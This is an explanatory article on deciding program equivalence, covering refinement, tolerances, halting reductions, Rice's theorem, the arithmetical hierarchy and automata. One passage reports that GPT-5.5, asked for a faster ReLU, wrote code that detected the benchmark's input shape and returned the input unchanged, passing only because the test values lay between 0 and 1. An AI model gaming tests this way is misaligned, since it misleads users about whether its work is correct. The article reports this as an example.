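# Deciding whether two programs compute the same function: undecidability and what partial methods can establish

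## What it means for two programs to compute the same function

Two programs compute the same function when they give the same result on every input, however different their code looks. Equivalence checking is the task of finding out whether two given programs do this, and researchers have worked on it since the early 1950s. The three short programs below each take a whole number n, zero or larger.

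```
sum_loop(n):      total = 0
                  for i from 1 to n: total = total + i
                  return total

sum_formula(n):   return n * (n + 1) / 2

sum_late(n):      total = 1
                  for i from 2 to n: total = total + i
                  return total
```

`sum_loop` adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while `sum_formula` computes n(n+1)/2 without a loop. They return the same result for every n, which can be proved by induction. Before the first round, the total is 0, which matches i(i+1)/2 for i = 0. If the total is i(i+1)/2 after round i, then adding i+1 makes it (i+1)(i+2)/2 after the next round, so after round n it is n(n+1)/2.

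`sum_late` is nearly a copy of `sum_loop`, but its starting value already includes the first round of the loop, a change a programmer might make for speed. The two programs agree for every positive integer n, but at n = 0 `sum_late` returns 1 and `sum_loop` returns 0. However many tests were run, they would not reveal the difference unless one of them used n = 0.

### Function, program and algorithm

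A program's function is the complete pairing of its inputs with its outputs. Some inputs may have no output, because a program can run forever. For example, a program that keeps subtracting 2 from n until it reaches exactly 0 halts on even numbers and never halts on odd ones. Its function is therefore a partial function, which assigns at most one output to each input. A total function assigns exactly one output to each input, and a total program halts on every input. In *Trends in Relational Program Verification*, Beckert and Ulbrich define a program slightly more generally, as a set of pairs of states, where each pair gives the values of all the program's variables at the start and at the end. For a deterministic program, that set is also a partial function.

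This definition ignores the program's text, speed and memory use. `sum_loop` needs n additions and `sum_formula` needs three operations, but they compute the same function. Speed and memory use don't always improve together. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured graphics-chip programs that language models had written to replace standard routines in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Of the best model's correct programs, 28% raised peak memory use.

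Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats algorithms as a level between programs and functions. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, are different algorithms for the same function, sorting a list, and each can be written as many different programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise relation captures "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, which a programmer can write with remainders or with repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, even though the question of whether they compute the same function has a definite answer.

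That answer is definite only once someone has fixed what counts as input and output and how the machine behaves. Zakharov (2012), in *Equivalence Checking Problem*, points out that formalising "program" and "behavior" in different ways produces many variants of the question. Ciobâcă, Lucanu and Buruiană (2020), in *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs*, compared two more ways of adding the numbers up to n. One program calls itself on n − 1 and then adds n, so the machine must store every pending addition on its stack, a memory area of limited size. The other keeps a running total and can run in a fixed amount of stack. With unlimited memory, the two are equivalent. On an ordinary Windows laptop, the self-calling version crashed from n = 43340 upwards, while the running-total version did not.

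Number formats can also make programs with mathematically equal formulas compute different functions. *PASDA* (Glock, Pichler and Pinzger, 2023) presents two Java methods as equivalent, but they are not. Apart from loops that change nothing, one returns x + y + 1 and the other returns 1 + x + y, where x is a 32-bit integer and y is a floating-point number. They differ when x is 2147483647, the largest 32-bit integer, and y is 0. Java evaluates each sum from left to right, so the first method converts x to floating point before adding and returns 2147483648. The second method first adds 1 to x in 32-bit integer arithmetic, which overflows, so it returns −2147483648.

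### Equivalence and its weaker relatives

Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, either both halt with the same output or both run forever. In *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, Godlin and Strichman (2008) call this full equivalence and split it into two conditions that can be proved separately: the programs give the same output whenever both halt, and they halt on the same inputs. For programs that can do useful work without ever halting, such as operating systems, they compare the sequences of outputs instead.

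**Partial equivalence** requires only that the programs agree on every input on which both halt. Two versions of Euclid's method are an example if the second number may be zero. On 5 and 0, the remainder version returns 5, while the subtraction version, run as a plain loop, subtracts 0 from 5 forever. Both halt and agree on positive numbers, so they are partially equivalent but not equivalent.

Partial equivalence can be a very weak guarantee. A program that never halts on any input is partially equivalent to every program. This includes a program that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1, although those two disagree on every input. A chain of rewrites, each checked only for partial equivalence, can therefore end in a program that disagrees with the original. Definitions of the term also vary. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) defines partial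 equivalence as agreement wherever the old version halts, which requires the new version to halt there too.

Compilers need a relation called **refinement**. One program refines another if it does only what the other's definition allows. Beckert and Ulbrich give the example of "x := 5", which refines "choose x such that x > 0". The original does not refine "x := 5", because it also permits 7, so the two are not equivalent. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains why requiring identical behaviour from a compiler is too strict. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, so the compiler has to pick one. Optimised code may also omit a division by zero whose result the program never uses.

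Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, show that refinement can hold in only one direction, using two small functions written for the compiler toolkit LLVM. The first divides x by y, and the second does the same but returns 8888 when y is zero. LLVM leaves division by zero undefined, so any result is acceptable there, including 8888, and the second function refines the first. The first does not refine the second, because it replaces a defined result with an undefined one. Refinement, unlike partial equivalence, is transitive, so if each compiler pass produces code that refines its input, the final machine code refines the source.

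A bug fix calls for another relation, since its purpose is to change the function. Charalambous and colleagues describe a routine that should trim a box by 2 in both width and height, but whose old version trims only the width. The corrected routine should not be equivalent to the old one, but a caller that reads only the width needs the width to stay the same. Their conditional equivalence requires the two versions to agree only on inputs where the old version already behaved properly, and they compare only the part of the output that the property in question concerns.

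**Agreement within a tolerance** is the usual standard for numerical code. Computers round after nearly every operation on fractions, so a change in the order of additions can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A strict comparison rejects the pair and a tolerant one accepts it. The common test in PyTorch, as *MKEvolve* (2026) sets it out, accepts an output if every entry satisfies

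|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol an allowance in proportion to the size of the correct value.

The formula also accepts programs that compute something else. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined a benchmark problem on softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The rows held 393,216 entries, so each correct weight was around 0.0000025. The allowance was 0.01, so an output of all zeros passes. Changing the allowance does not always help. In *MKEvolve*'s case studies of composite operations in 16-bit arithmetic, every fixed threshold either rejected correct outputs or missed bugs that the researchers had planted. Differences within the allowance can also add up. With an allowance of 0.01, 0 agrees with 0.008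 and 0.008 agrees with 0.016, but 0 does not agree with 0.016.

### A trusted program as the specification

A specification defines what a program should do. One can model it as a set of allowed input-output pairs, and a program meets it if every run produces a pair from the set. A reference program is a simple, trusted program that serves as the specification for a faster or more complicated one. If the reference program is total, it fixes exactly one allowed output for each input, so checking whether the other program meets the specification means checking whether the two programs are equivalent. `sum_loop` could be the reference program for `sum_formula` because, although slow, it clearly adds the right numbers.

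Often the reference is the previous version of the same code. Godlin and Strichman call this practice regression verification. They argue that it spares people from writing a specification for code that is hard to specify, and that the comparison should be easier because most of the code has not changed. Beckert and Ulbrich likewise find that the effort depends mainly on the size of the difference between the programs, whereas ordinary verification gets harder as the program gets larger. However, a program equivalent to a faulty reference has the same faults.

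Many specifications allow more than one output for the same input. "Given n ≥ 2, return a divisor of n greater than 1" allows 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 when n is 12. A program that returns the smallest such divisor and a program that returns the largest both meet the specification, but they compute different functions. Checking for equivalence with a single reference program would wrongly reject at least one of them.

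Whether a program meets a specification can be expressed as an equivalence question by using a second program that checks answers. Let V(n, d) return true exactly when d is an allowed answer for n, and let P be the program under test. A combined program runs P on n and passes the result to V. P meets the specification if and only if this combined program is equivalent to one that always returns true. The conversion also works in the other direction, so restating either problem as the other does not avoid its difficulty. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) turns an equivalence question into an ordinary verification question by creating a program that calls both functions on the same input and asserts that their results match.

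### Decidable questions, sound checkers and three verdicts

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with yes on exactly the yes cases and may run forever on the others. Whether two total programs on whole numbers differ anywhere is semi-decidable, because an algorithm can run both on 0, 1, 2, and so on, and halt with yes at the first disagreement. On `sum_loop` and `sum_late` it halts at once. On `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` it never halts, and the runs so far never rule out a disagreement on a later number.

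Equivalence is undecidable for programs in general, as the next section proves. Godlin and Strichman define six notions of equivalence and list only one as decidable, for variables with finitely many possible values. It requires the two programs to agree on runs in which no loop repeats more than k times and no chain of recursive calls goes deeper than k.

Practical checkers therefore do not try to decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A sound checker never declares two programs equivalent when they are not. A complete checker recognises every equivalent pair in the class it covers. Neither property is useful alone, because a checker that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "equivalent" is complete. Leroy similarly notes that a compiler that rejects every source program counts as formally verified, although it is useless. A checker can have both properties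 on a restricted class of programs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) states that both hold for Volta, a checker for machine-learning programs on graphics chips, which relies on knowing the sizes of the data in advance.

A practical checker gives one of three verdicts: equivalent, different, or unknown. A "different" verdict normally comes with a counterexample, an input on which the two programs behave differently, such as n = 0 for `sum_loop` and `sum_late`. Anyone can confirm it by running both programs on that input, provided both halt. An "equivalent" verdict can't be confirmed this way, and the user must trust the checker or examine a proof, so soundness matters more than completeness to most users. Human judgement is not an adequate substitute for a checker. When Charalambous and colleagues ran their checker on a public collection of C programs, it produced no false proofs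 of equivalence and found nine pairs that the collection had mislabelled as equivalent.

Equivalence checkers often return "unknown". On 141 pairs of Java programs, Glock and colleagues' tool classified 61% correctly with a time limit of ten seconds, and 74% with an hour. When it found no proof, it made an educated guess of "maybe equivalent" or "maybe non-equivalent". For pairs that really were equivalent, 70–75% of these guesses were right. Undecidability is only one cause of such failures. Lopes and Regehr note that their checker, Alive2, restricts how it treats loops enough to make its problem decidable, but still often gives up because the search takes too long.

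### Who needs the answer

Compiler writers care whether two programs compute the same function because a compiler rewrites every program it compiles. An error in that rewriting can silently turn correct source code into an incorrect executable. For safety-critical software, Leroy observes, such an error can also mean that what engineers have proved about the source code no longer holds for the executable.

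Programmers who refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does) or port it to another language or machine need the same assurance for changes made by hand. Godlin and Strichman mention that Intel used equivalence proofs to check that new microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, was backward compatible. Even small edits can go wrong. Charalambous and colleagues cite a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes across major operating systems were incorrect.

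More recently, language models have begun to do some of the rewriting. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, argue that a model's rewrite carries an implicit claim of unchanged behaviour, and that without an independent check this claim is only as reliable as the model's reasoning. One of their examples is a loop that draws the Mandelbrot set. The original computes 2xy, and the optimised version computes (x + y)² − x² − y², which reuses squares it has already computed. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently in floating point, so whether this textbook optimisation preserves behaviour depends on which notion of agreement the user wants.

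Other rewrites fail under all of these notions. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a faster version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The program it wrote checked whether its input had the dimensions used in the benchmark and, if so, returned the input unchanged. It passed the standard test because the benchmark drew all its test numbers from between 0 and 1. The measured speedup was 374 times.

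## Why no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs

No algorithm can correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs. Such an algorithm would catch every error like the one in GPT-5.5's version of ReLU, but it would also solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a program M halts on an input w. M can be any program in a general-purpose language, with no limit on its running time or memory. A program's text is data, so one program can take another as input and run it step by step, as an interpreter does.

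Suppose someone had written a program `halts(M, w)` that always stops and correctly returns true or false. Then anyone could write this one:

```
contrary(M):   if halts(M, M): loop forever
               otherwise:      return 0
```

`contrary` uses `halts` to check whether M halts when given its own text as input, then does the opposite. If `contrary` halts on its own text, `halts` returns true, so `contrary` loops forever. If it never halts on its own text, `halts` returns false, so `contrary` returns 0 and halts. Both cases are contradictory, so `halts` cannot exist.

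Halting is semi-decidable because, if M halts on w, running it will eventually confirm this. Non-halting is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate steps of the check for halting and the check for non-halting. Exactly one of them would eventually answer yes, which would decide the halting problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits Emil Post (1944) with the general rule that a question is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable.

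### From halting to equivalence

A reduction translates every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer, so any method for the second would also solve the first. To reduce halting to equivalence, we take any M and w and write three short programs.

```
zero(x):    return 0

wait(x):    run M on w
            return 0

alarm(x):   run M on w for at most x steps
            if M has halted: return 1
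            otherwise:       return 0
```

Given a program M and an input w, let `wait` be the program that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and then returns 0. Let `zero` be the program that returns 0 for every input. If M halts on w, `wait` also returns 0 for every input, and if M never halts on w, `wait` never returns anything. The two programs are therefore equivalent exactly when M halts on w. An algorithm that decided equivalence could decide whether M halts on w by checking `wait` against `zero`. Writing the text of `wait` does not involve running M, so this step always finishes.

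`wait` and `zero` can differ only in whether they halt, so they are partially equivalent whatever M does. But equivalence is undecidable even when both programs are guaranteed to halt, as comparing `alarm` with `zero` shows. `alarm` runs M for at most x steps and then stops, so it is total. If M never halts on w, `alarm` returns 0 for every x. If M halts after t steps, `alarm` returns 0 for x below t and 1 from t onwards. So `alarm` and `zero` are equivalent exactly when M never halts on w, and deciding their equivalence would again decide the halting problem. Partial equivalence is also undecidable, because for total programs it is the same as equivalence.

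Equivalence is undecidable even for programs that are guaranteed to run fast. *Complexity of Equivalence Relations and Preorders from Computability Theory* (Ianovski, Miller and colleagues, 2013) proves this for programs with a built-in clock that stops them after a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length. The idea is close to `alarm`, except that the input's length, rather than its value, limits how long M runs.

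### Refuting is easier than confirming

The same programs show that neither equivalence nor difference is semi-decidable for programs in general. `wait` differs from `zero` exactly when M never halts on w, so a procedure that could confirm every difference between programs would also confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. `alarm` is equivalent to `zero` in exactly the same cases, so a procedure that could confirm every equivalence is impossible too.

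If two total programs differ, testing them on each input in turn will eventually find a disagreement, but `alarm` shows that no procedure can confirm equivalence for every equivalent pair. Nor can an algorithm compute, from the text of any two total programs, a number N such that agreement up to N guarantees agreement everywhere, because testing up to N would then decide equivalence. With `alarm`, the first disagreement comes when M halts, and no algorithm can compute an upper bound on that time for every M that halts.

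Some differences can still be confirmed when the programs may run forever. If both halt on some input with different outputs, a search that keeps adding inputs and allowing more steps will eventually find that difference. But if one program halts on an input and the other does not, running the second one longer never shows that it will not halt.

Proving that two very short total programs are equivalent can be extremely hard. For example, one such program reads its input as a code for four positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, and returns 1 if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and 0 otherwise. Its equivalence to `zero` is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

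### Rice's theorem

Many properties of a single program are also undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, so that equivalent programs always share it. "Returns 0 on input 5" is semantic. "Contains a loop" and "halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps" are not, because equivalent programs can differ on them. Both of these non-semantic properties are easy to check. A semantic property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

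The proof is a small extension of `wait`. Let S be a non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that programs that never halt on any input lack it. (If they have it, use "lacks S" as the property instead.) Since S is non-trivial, some program G has it. For any M and w, write

```
test(x):   run M on w
           return G(x)
```

If M halts on w, `test` is equivalent to G and so has property S. If M never halts on w, `test` never halts on any input and so lacks S. An algorithm that decided S could therefore be used to decide the halting problem.

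For any fixed reference program R, the property "computes the same function as R" is semantic, and it is nontrivial because R has it and some other programs don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has this property. The limit applies even to a tool built for a single reference, such as one that only checks whether programs match a particular sorting program.

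If R is total, meaning it halts on every input, no algorithm can confirm every program that matches it. For any machine M and input w, we can construct a program that returns R(x) + 1 if M halts on w within x steps, and R(x) otherwise. This program is total, and it matches R exactly when M never halts on w. An algorithm that confirmed every match could therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. The question thus remains undecidable even if the candidates are restricted to total programs.

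That restriction does weaken Rice's theorem for other properties. If every candidate program is total, one can find out whether it returns 0 on input 5 by running it. The original theorem, in Rice's 1953 paper *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, concerns the set of all outputs a program produces, and in that form it holds for total programs too. No algorithm can decide whether 0 ever appears among a total program's outputs, because no finite number of runs can rule it out. Rice also proved that, for any given set, no algorithm can confirm all the programs that produce exactly that set.

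The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs. Rice notes that there will be "special methods for particular functions", and any given pair of programs has a definite answer that someone may well find. The same limit applies to other uses of the theorem, including arguments about whether anyone can verify that an AI system is aligned.

### Counting quantifiers

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many times "for all" and "there exists" must alternate in front of a condition that an algorithm can check. "M halts on w" needs one quantifier, because it means that there exists a number s such that M halts on w within s steps. An algorithm can check the part after the quantifier by running M on w for s steps. Class names start with Σ (sigma) for questions that begin with "there exists" and Π (pi) for those that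 begin with "for all", and the subscript is the number of blocks of quantifiers. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, because a single number can encode a pair.

| Level | Form | Questions about programs |
|---|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | there exists | Does M halt on w? Do two total programs differ? |
| Π⁰₁ | for all | Does M run forever on w? Are two total programs equivalent? Are two programs partially equivalent? |
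| Σ⁰₂ | there exists, for all | Does M halt on only finitely many inputs? Do two programs differ? |
| Π⁰₂ | for all, there exists | Is M total? Are two programs equivalent? |
| Σ⁰₃ | there exists, for all, there exists | Does M halt on all but finitely many inputs? Does any program meet this specification? |

Equivalence belongs to Π⁰₂ because one can write it as follows. Programs P and Q are equivalent if and only if

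for all x and s, there exists t such that, if either program halts on x within s steps, the other halts on x within t steps with the same output.

A formula like this shows only that equivalence is no higher than Π⁰₂. *The arithmetic hierarchy* (Hadzilacos, 2025) points out that rearranging the quantifiers of a similar formula for equivalence gives three alternations instead of two, so a formula can make a question look harder than it is. To show that no simpler formula exists, we must prove that equivalence is complete for Π⁰₂, which means that every Π⁰₂ question reduces to it. A complete question cannot also belong to a lower level, because each level contains questions that the levels below it do not.

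The proof goes through totality, the question whether a program halts on every input. Take any Π⁰₂ question, "for all y, does there exist z such that C(y, z)?", where C is a condition that an algorithm can check. Turn it into a search:

```
search(y):   z = 0
             while C(y, z) is false: z = z + 1
             return 0
```

`search` halts on y exactly when a suitable z exists, so it is total exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. Every Π⁰₂ question therefore reduces to totality. Totality reduces to equivalence because, for any program M, the program "run M on x, then return 0" is equivalent to `zero` exactly when M is total. This proves that equivalence is Π⁰₂-complete, even when one of the two programs is always `zero`.

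For example, the twin prime conjecture states that for every n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If `search` looks for such a p, the conjecture is true exactly when `search` and `zero` are equivalent.

The level also determines how much a solution to the halting problem would help. Suppose we had an oracle, a device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. It could decide whether two total programs are equivalent by answering one question, whether a program that searches for a disagreement between them ever halts. The oracle would not be enough for programs in general, as El-Korashy notes in *On the Π⁰₂-Completeness of Contextual Equivalence*. We could take the inputs in turn, ask whether each program halts, and compare the outputs where both do. This would find every difference, including those where only one program halts, but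 it would not confirm every equivalence, which is also the limit for total programs without the oracle.

The result does not depend on the style of programming language. Endrullis, Hendriks and Bakhshi (2012), in *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects*, studied the lambda calculus, the small formal language on which functional programming languages are based. They count two expressions as equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never affects whether evaluation reaches a result. Equivalence in this sense is also Π⁰₂-complete. They also cite an earlier finding about systems of equations that define infinite data, such as endless lists. If evaluation is certain to produce every part of the data, equality is only Π⁰₁, the same level as equivalence of total programs.

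Ianovski and colleagues proved that equivalence of the quadratic-time programs described earlier is Π⁰₁-complete in a strict sense. Given any Π⁰₁ equivalence relation, an algorithm can assign a program to each object separately, without seeing the pair, so that two objects are related exactly when their programs compute the same function. They also showed that no equivalence relation is complete in this sense for Π⁰₂ or any higher Π⁰ₙ level.

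### Asking whether any suitable program exists

Program synthesis looks for a program that meets a given specification. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, asked how hard it is to decide whether such a program exists. The question is whether there exists a program such that, for every input, there exists a finite run that ends in an allowed output. These three alternating quantifiers put the problem in Σ⁰₃.

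To prove completeness, Kim started from a question already known to be Σ⁰₃-complete, whether a given program g halts on all but finitely many inputs. A program meets Kim's specification if its text fixes a single bound for all inputs and, for every input above that bound, it produces a record of g halting on that input. Such a program exists exactly when g halts on all but finitely many inputs.

Checking whether a given program meets a specification is easier than deciding whether any program does. If an algorithm can test whether a single output is allowed, then verifying that the program always halts with an allowed output is Π⁰₂-complete, like equivalence. With a perfect verifier, one could test all programs in order of length and stop at the first that passes. But if no program meets the specification, the search never ends, and Kim's result implies that no procedure could recognise every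 such case, even with the verifier.

Kim gives an example in a tiny language whose programs can only assign constants to a variable x, optionally after comparing another variable y with constants. The task is to copy y into x. A program can handle any finite list of values with one comparison for each, but every program fails on a value larger than all its constants. A common synthesis method finds an input on which the current program fails, adds it to a list of examples, and looks for a program that handles the whole list. On this task it would run forever. If the program only has to be right on a fixed, finite list of examples, the question of whether a correct program exists drops to Σ⁰₁, and a search finds one whenever it exists.

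When the specification is a total reference program, that program satisfies it, so a satisfying program exists. The remaining work is to find a faster program and check that it is equivalent.

### Equivalences that a theory cannot prove

Induction proved `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` equivalent, which no number of tests could do, but formal proofs have the same limit as algorithms. A formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) has mechanical rules for checking proofs, so a computer can list all its theorems. A theory is sound, in the sense used here, if it proves no false statement about programs. If a sound theory proved every true equivalence, one could confirm any equivalence by waiting for it to appear in the list, and equivalence would be semi-decidable. It is not, so every sound theory fails to prove some true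 equivalences. The same argument works for total programs. For some M that never halts on w, `alarm` and `zero` agree on every input, but the theory cannot prove it.

One might expect the missed pairs to consist of huge or obscure programs. Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, proved that they need not be. Let T be any sound theory that includes Peano arithmetic. For every program p there is a program q that computes the same function, with

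time of q on x ≤ c × (|p| + |x| + time of p on x)  and  |q| ≤ d × |p|,

yet T contains no proof that p and q are equivalent. Here |p|, |q| and |x| are lengths in binary digits, and c and d are small constants that do not depend on p or x. For a total program p, one can write q like this:

```
q(x):   search for x steps for a proof in T that q and p are equivalent
        if the search has found one: return p(x) + 1
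        otherwise:                   return p(x)
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use a copy of its own text, so q can refer to itself. Suppose T contained a proof that q and p are equivalent. The search would find it after some number of steps s, and q would return p(x) + 1 for every x ≥ s. The programs would then differ, so T would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. Hence T contains no such proof, the search never succeeds, and q returns p(x) on every input. Case and Ralston keep q fast by slowing the proof search so that each check takes time proportional to the length of x.

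If p halts on only finitely many inputs, adding 1 to its output may never make a difference, because p may produce no output beyond s. For such programs, q returns 0 when the search succeeds, so a proof of equivalence would make q halt on infinitely many inputs, unlike p. For every p, at least one of the two versions of q works, but no algorithm can always pick a working one. Case and Ralston prove that any algorithm that turns each program into a single new program must, for some p, produce one that is provably equivalent to p.

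T cannot reproduce the short argument that q matches p because that argument assumes that T is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness. Adding the soundness of T as an axiom gives a stronger theory that proves this pair equivalent, but there are other equivalent pairs that the stronger theory cannot prove equivalent.

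This is a weak reason to worry about ordinary optimised code. The proof search in q is there only to defeat T. A programmer who reorders a loop or replaces a sum with a formula usually has a reason to think the result stays the same. Such reasons tend to fit within standard mathematics, so the difficulty is normally in finding the proof.

### Real computers have finite memory

All these proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ possible states. If a deterministic program runs for more than 2ᵇ steps without halting, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. Halting is therefore decidable on such a machine, and so is equivalence, since one can try every possible input.

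The objection is correct, but the numbers grow too quickly for it to help much. The table assumes a billion test cases per second.

| Input | Number of cases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| one 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 4 seconds |
| two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |
| a list of 100 32-bit numbers | about 10⁹⁶³ | – |

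For the cases at the top of the table, trying every input is a practical way to prove equivalence if each run is quick. `sum_loop` is too slow, because running it separately on every 32-bit number takes about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ additions, or 292 years at a billion additions per second. The bound on halting is even less practical to use than the count of inputs, because one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

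Finite memory can also change whether two programs are equivalent. `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` are equivalent when whole numbers can be any size. If both use unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, they still agree for every n below 2³². At n = 2³², or 4,294,967,296, the correct sum still fits into 64 bits, and `sum_loop` returns 9,223,372,039,002,259,456. But the product n(n + 1) no longer fits, so `sum_formula` halves the remainder and returns 2,147,483,648. Checking every unsigned 32-bit input would miss this first disagreement, because the largest such input is 2³² − 1.

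Equivalence is still hard to decide when the inputs are limited. If x is a 64-bit number, `alarm` and `zero` always agree exactly when M is still running after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. A version of Turing's argument with a step limit shows that any method that answers such questions for every M needs time exponential in the number of bits in x. A faster method is possible only if M is restricted, and with strong enough restrictions on the language, equivalence becomes decidable even for inputs of unlimited size.

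## Restricted languages in which equivalence can be decided

The undecidability proofs build a program that runs an arbitrary program M inside itself. If a language is too weak for this, its equivalence problem may be decidable, even when inputs can have any length. A language can be weak because it limits memory or loops, or because it treats the basic operations as unknown. Adding a single feature, such as a second stack or an addition instruction, can make equivalence undecidable again.

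### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string once, from left to right. Its only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed, finite set. The current state and the next character determine the next state. The automaton outputs yes if it ends in an accepting state and no otherwise.

Suppose two automata are both meant to accept the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. Automaton A has two states, E for even and O for odd. It starts in E, changes state on every 1 and accepts in E. Automaton B counts the 1s modulo 4, using states b0, b1, b2 and b3. It starts in b0 and accepts in b0 and b2. Both stay in the same state when they read a 0.

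Hopcroft and Karp's 1971 merging algorithm assumes that the two start states are equivalent and computes which other states would then have to be equivalent too. Whenever it merges two states, it follows each character from both and merges the two states that character leads to.

| States to merge | Reason | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| E and b0 | both are start states | {E, b0} |
| O and b1 | reading 1 from E and b0 | {E, b0}, {O, b1} |
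| E and b2 | reading 1 from O and b1 | {E, b0, b2}, {O, b1} |
| O and b3 | reading 1 from E and b2 | {E, b0, b2}, {O, b1, b3} |
| E and b0 | reading 1 from O and b3 | no change |

No group contains both an accepting and a rejecting state, so the automata are equivalent. If b2 were a rejecting state, the algorithm would stop at the third row, where E accepts and b2 rejects. The string 11, which leads there, would be a counterexample.

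Two automata with 1,000 states each have a million pairs of states, but each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so at most 1,999 merges are possible. A union-find data structure tracks the groups with very little computation, so for a fixed alphabet the total time is almost proportional to the number of states.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Two such automata can be compared by making them deterministic, which means tracking the set of states each could be in, but this can turn n states into 2ⁿ. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 31 states can accept the strings whose 30th character from the end is 1. At any 1, it can choose to treat that character as the 30th from the end, and it then accepts if exactly 29 more characters follow. A deterministic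 automaton needs a different state for each possible pattern of 1s in the last 30 characters, which takes 2³⁰ states, more than a billion.

*Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (Poças, Silva and Vasconcelos, 2024) lists equivalence of nondeterministic automata as PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore decide it using memory polynomial in the size of the automata, and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved in polynomial memory. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

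### Pushdown automata

A pushdown automaton also has a stack, an unlimited memory in which it can add and remove symbols only at the top. A stack can record which function calls have not yet returned, so pushdown automata are a natural model of recursive programs if we ignore the programs' data.

Equivalence is undecidable for pushdown automata in general. One can write a run of a program M on an input w as a string of snapshots, with every second snapshot reversed. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can accept exactly those strings that are not a correct record of M halting on w. It guesses where the error is, pushes one snapshot onto the stack, and pops it while reading the next to check that the second does not follow from the first. This automaton accepts every string exactly when M never halts on w, so deciding whether it is equivalent to an automaton that accepts everything would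 decide whether M halts on w.

This proof relies on nondeterminism, so it does not apply to deterministic pushdown automata. Ginsburg and Greibach asked in 1966 whether equivalence is decidable for deterministic machines, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is. The full proof fills 166 journal pages and won the 2002 Gödel Prize (SIGACT, 2002). The method runs two searches side by side, one for a string on which the automata differ and one for a proof that they are equivalent. The hard part was finding a proof system in which every equivalent pair has a finite proof, which no sound theory can provide for programs in general.

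Knowing that two searches will end does not tell us how long they will take. Colin Stirling later found a procedure with an upper bound, which is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on) whose height grows with the size of the automata. This class, TOWER, is still the best upper bound in the table of known results in Jančar and Schmitz's *Bisimulation Equivalence of First-Order Grammars is ACKERMANN-Complete* (2019). The best lower bound is only P-hardness, which does not exclude a polynomial-time algorithm. *On long words avoiding Zimin patterns* (2019) found an obstacle to narrowing the gap. The known upper-bound proofs all depend on the same function, which grows faster than any tower of fixed height, so a much better bound would need a different kind of proof.

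Small examples can be solved in practice despite the worst case. Henry and Sénizergues, in *LALBLC*, describe a program that returns either a proof of equivalence or a string that distinguishes the two automata. They measure an example's size by the total length of the right-hand sides of its grammar rules. One of their search strategies proved equivalences of size 34, 36 and 51 in at most 11 seconds each, but did not finish an example of size 86 within the one-hour limit.

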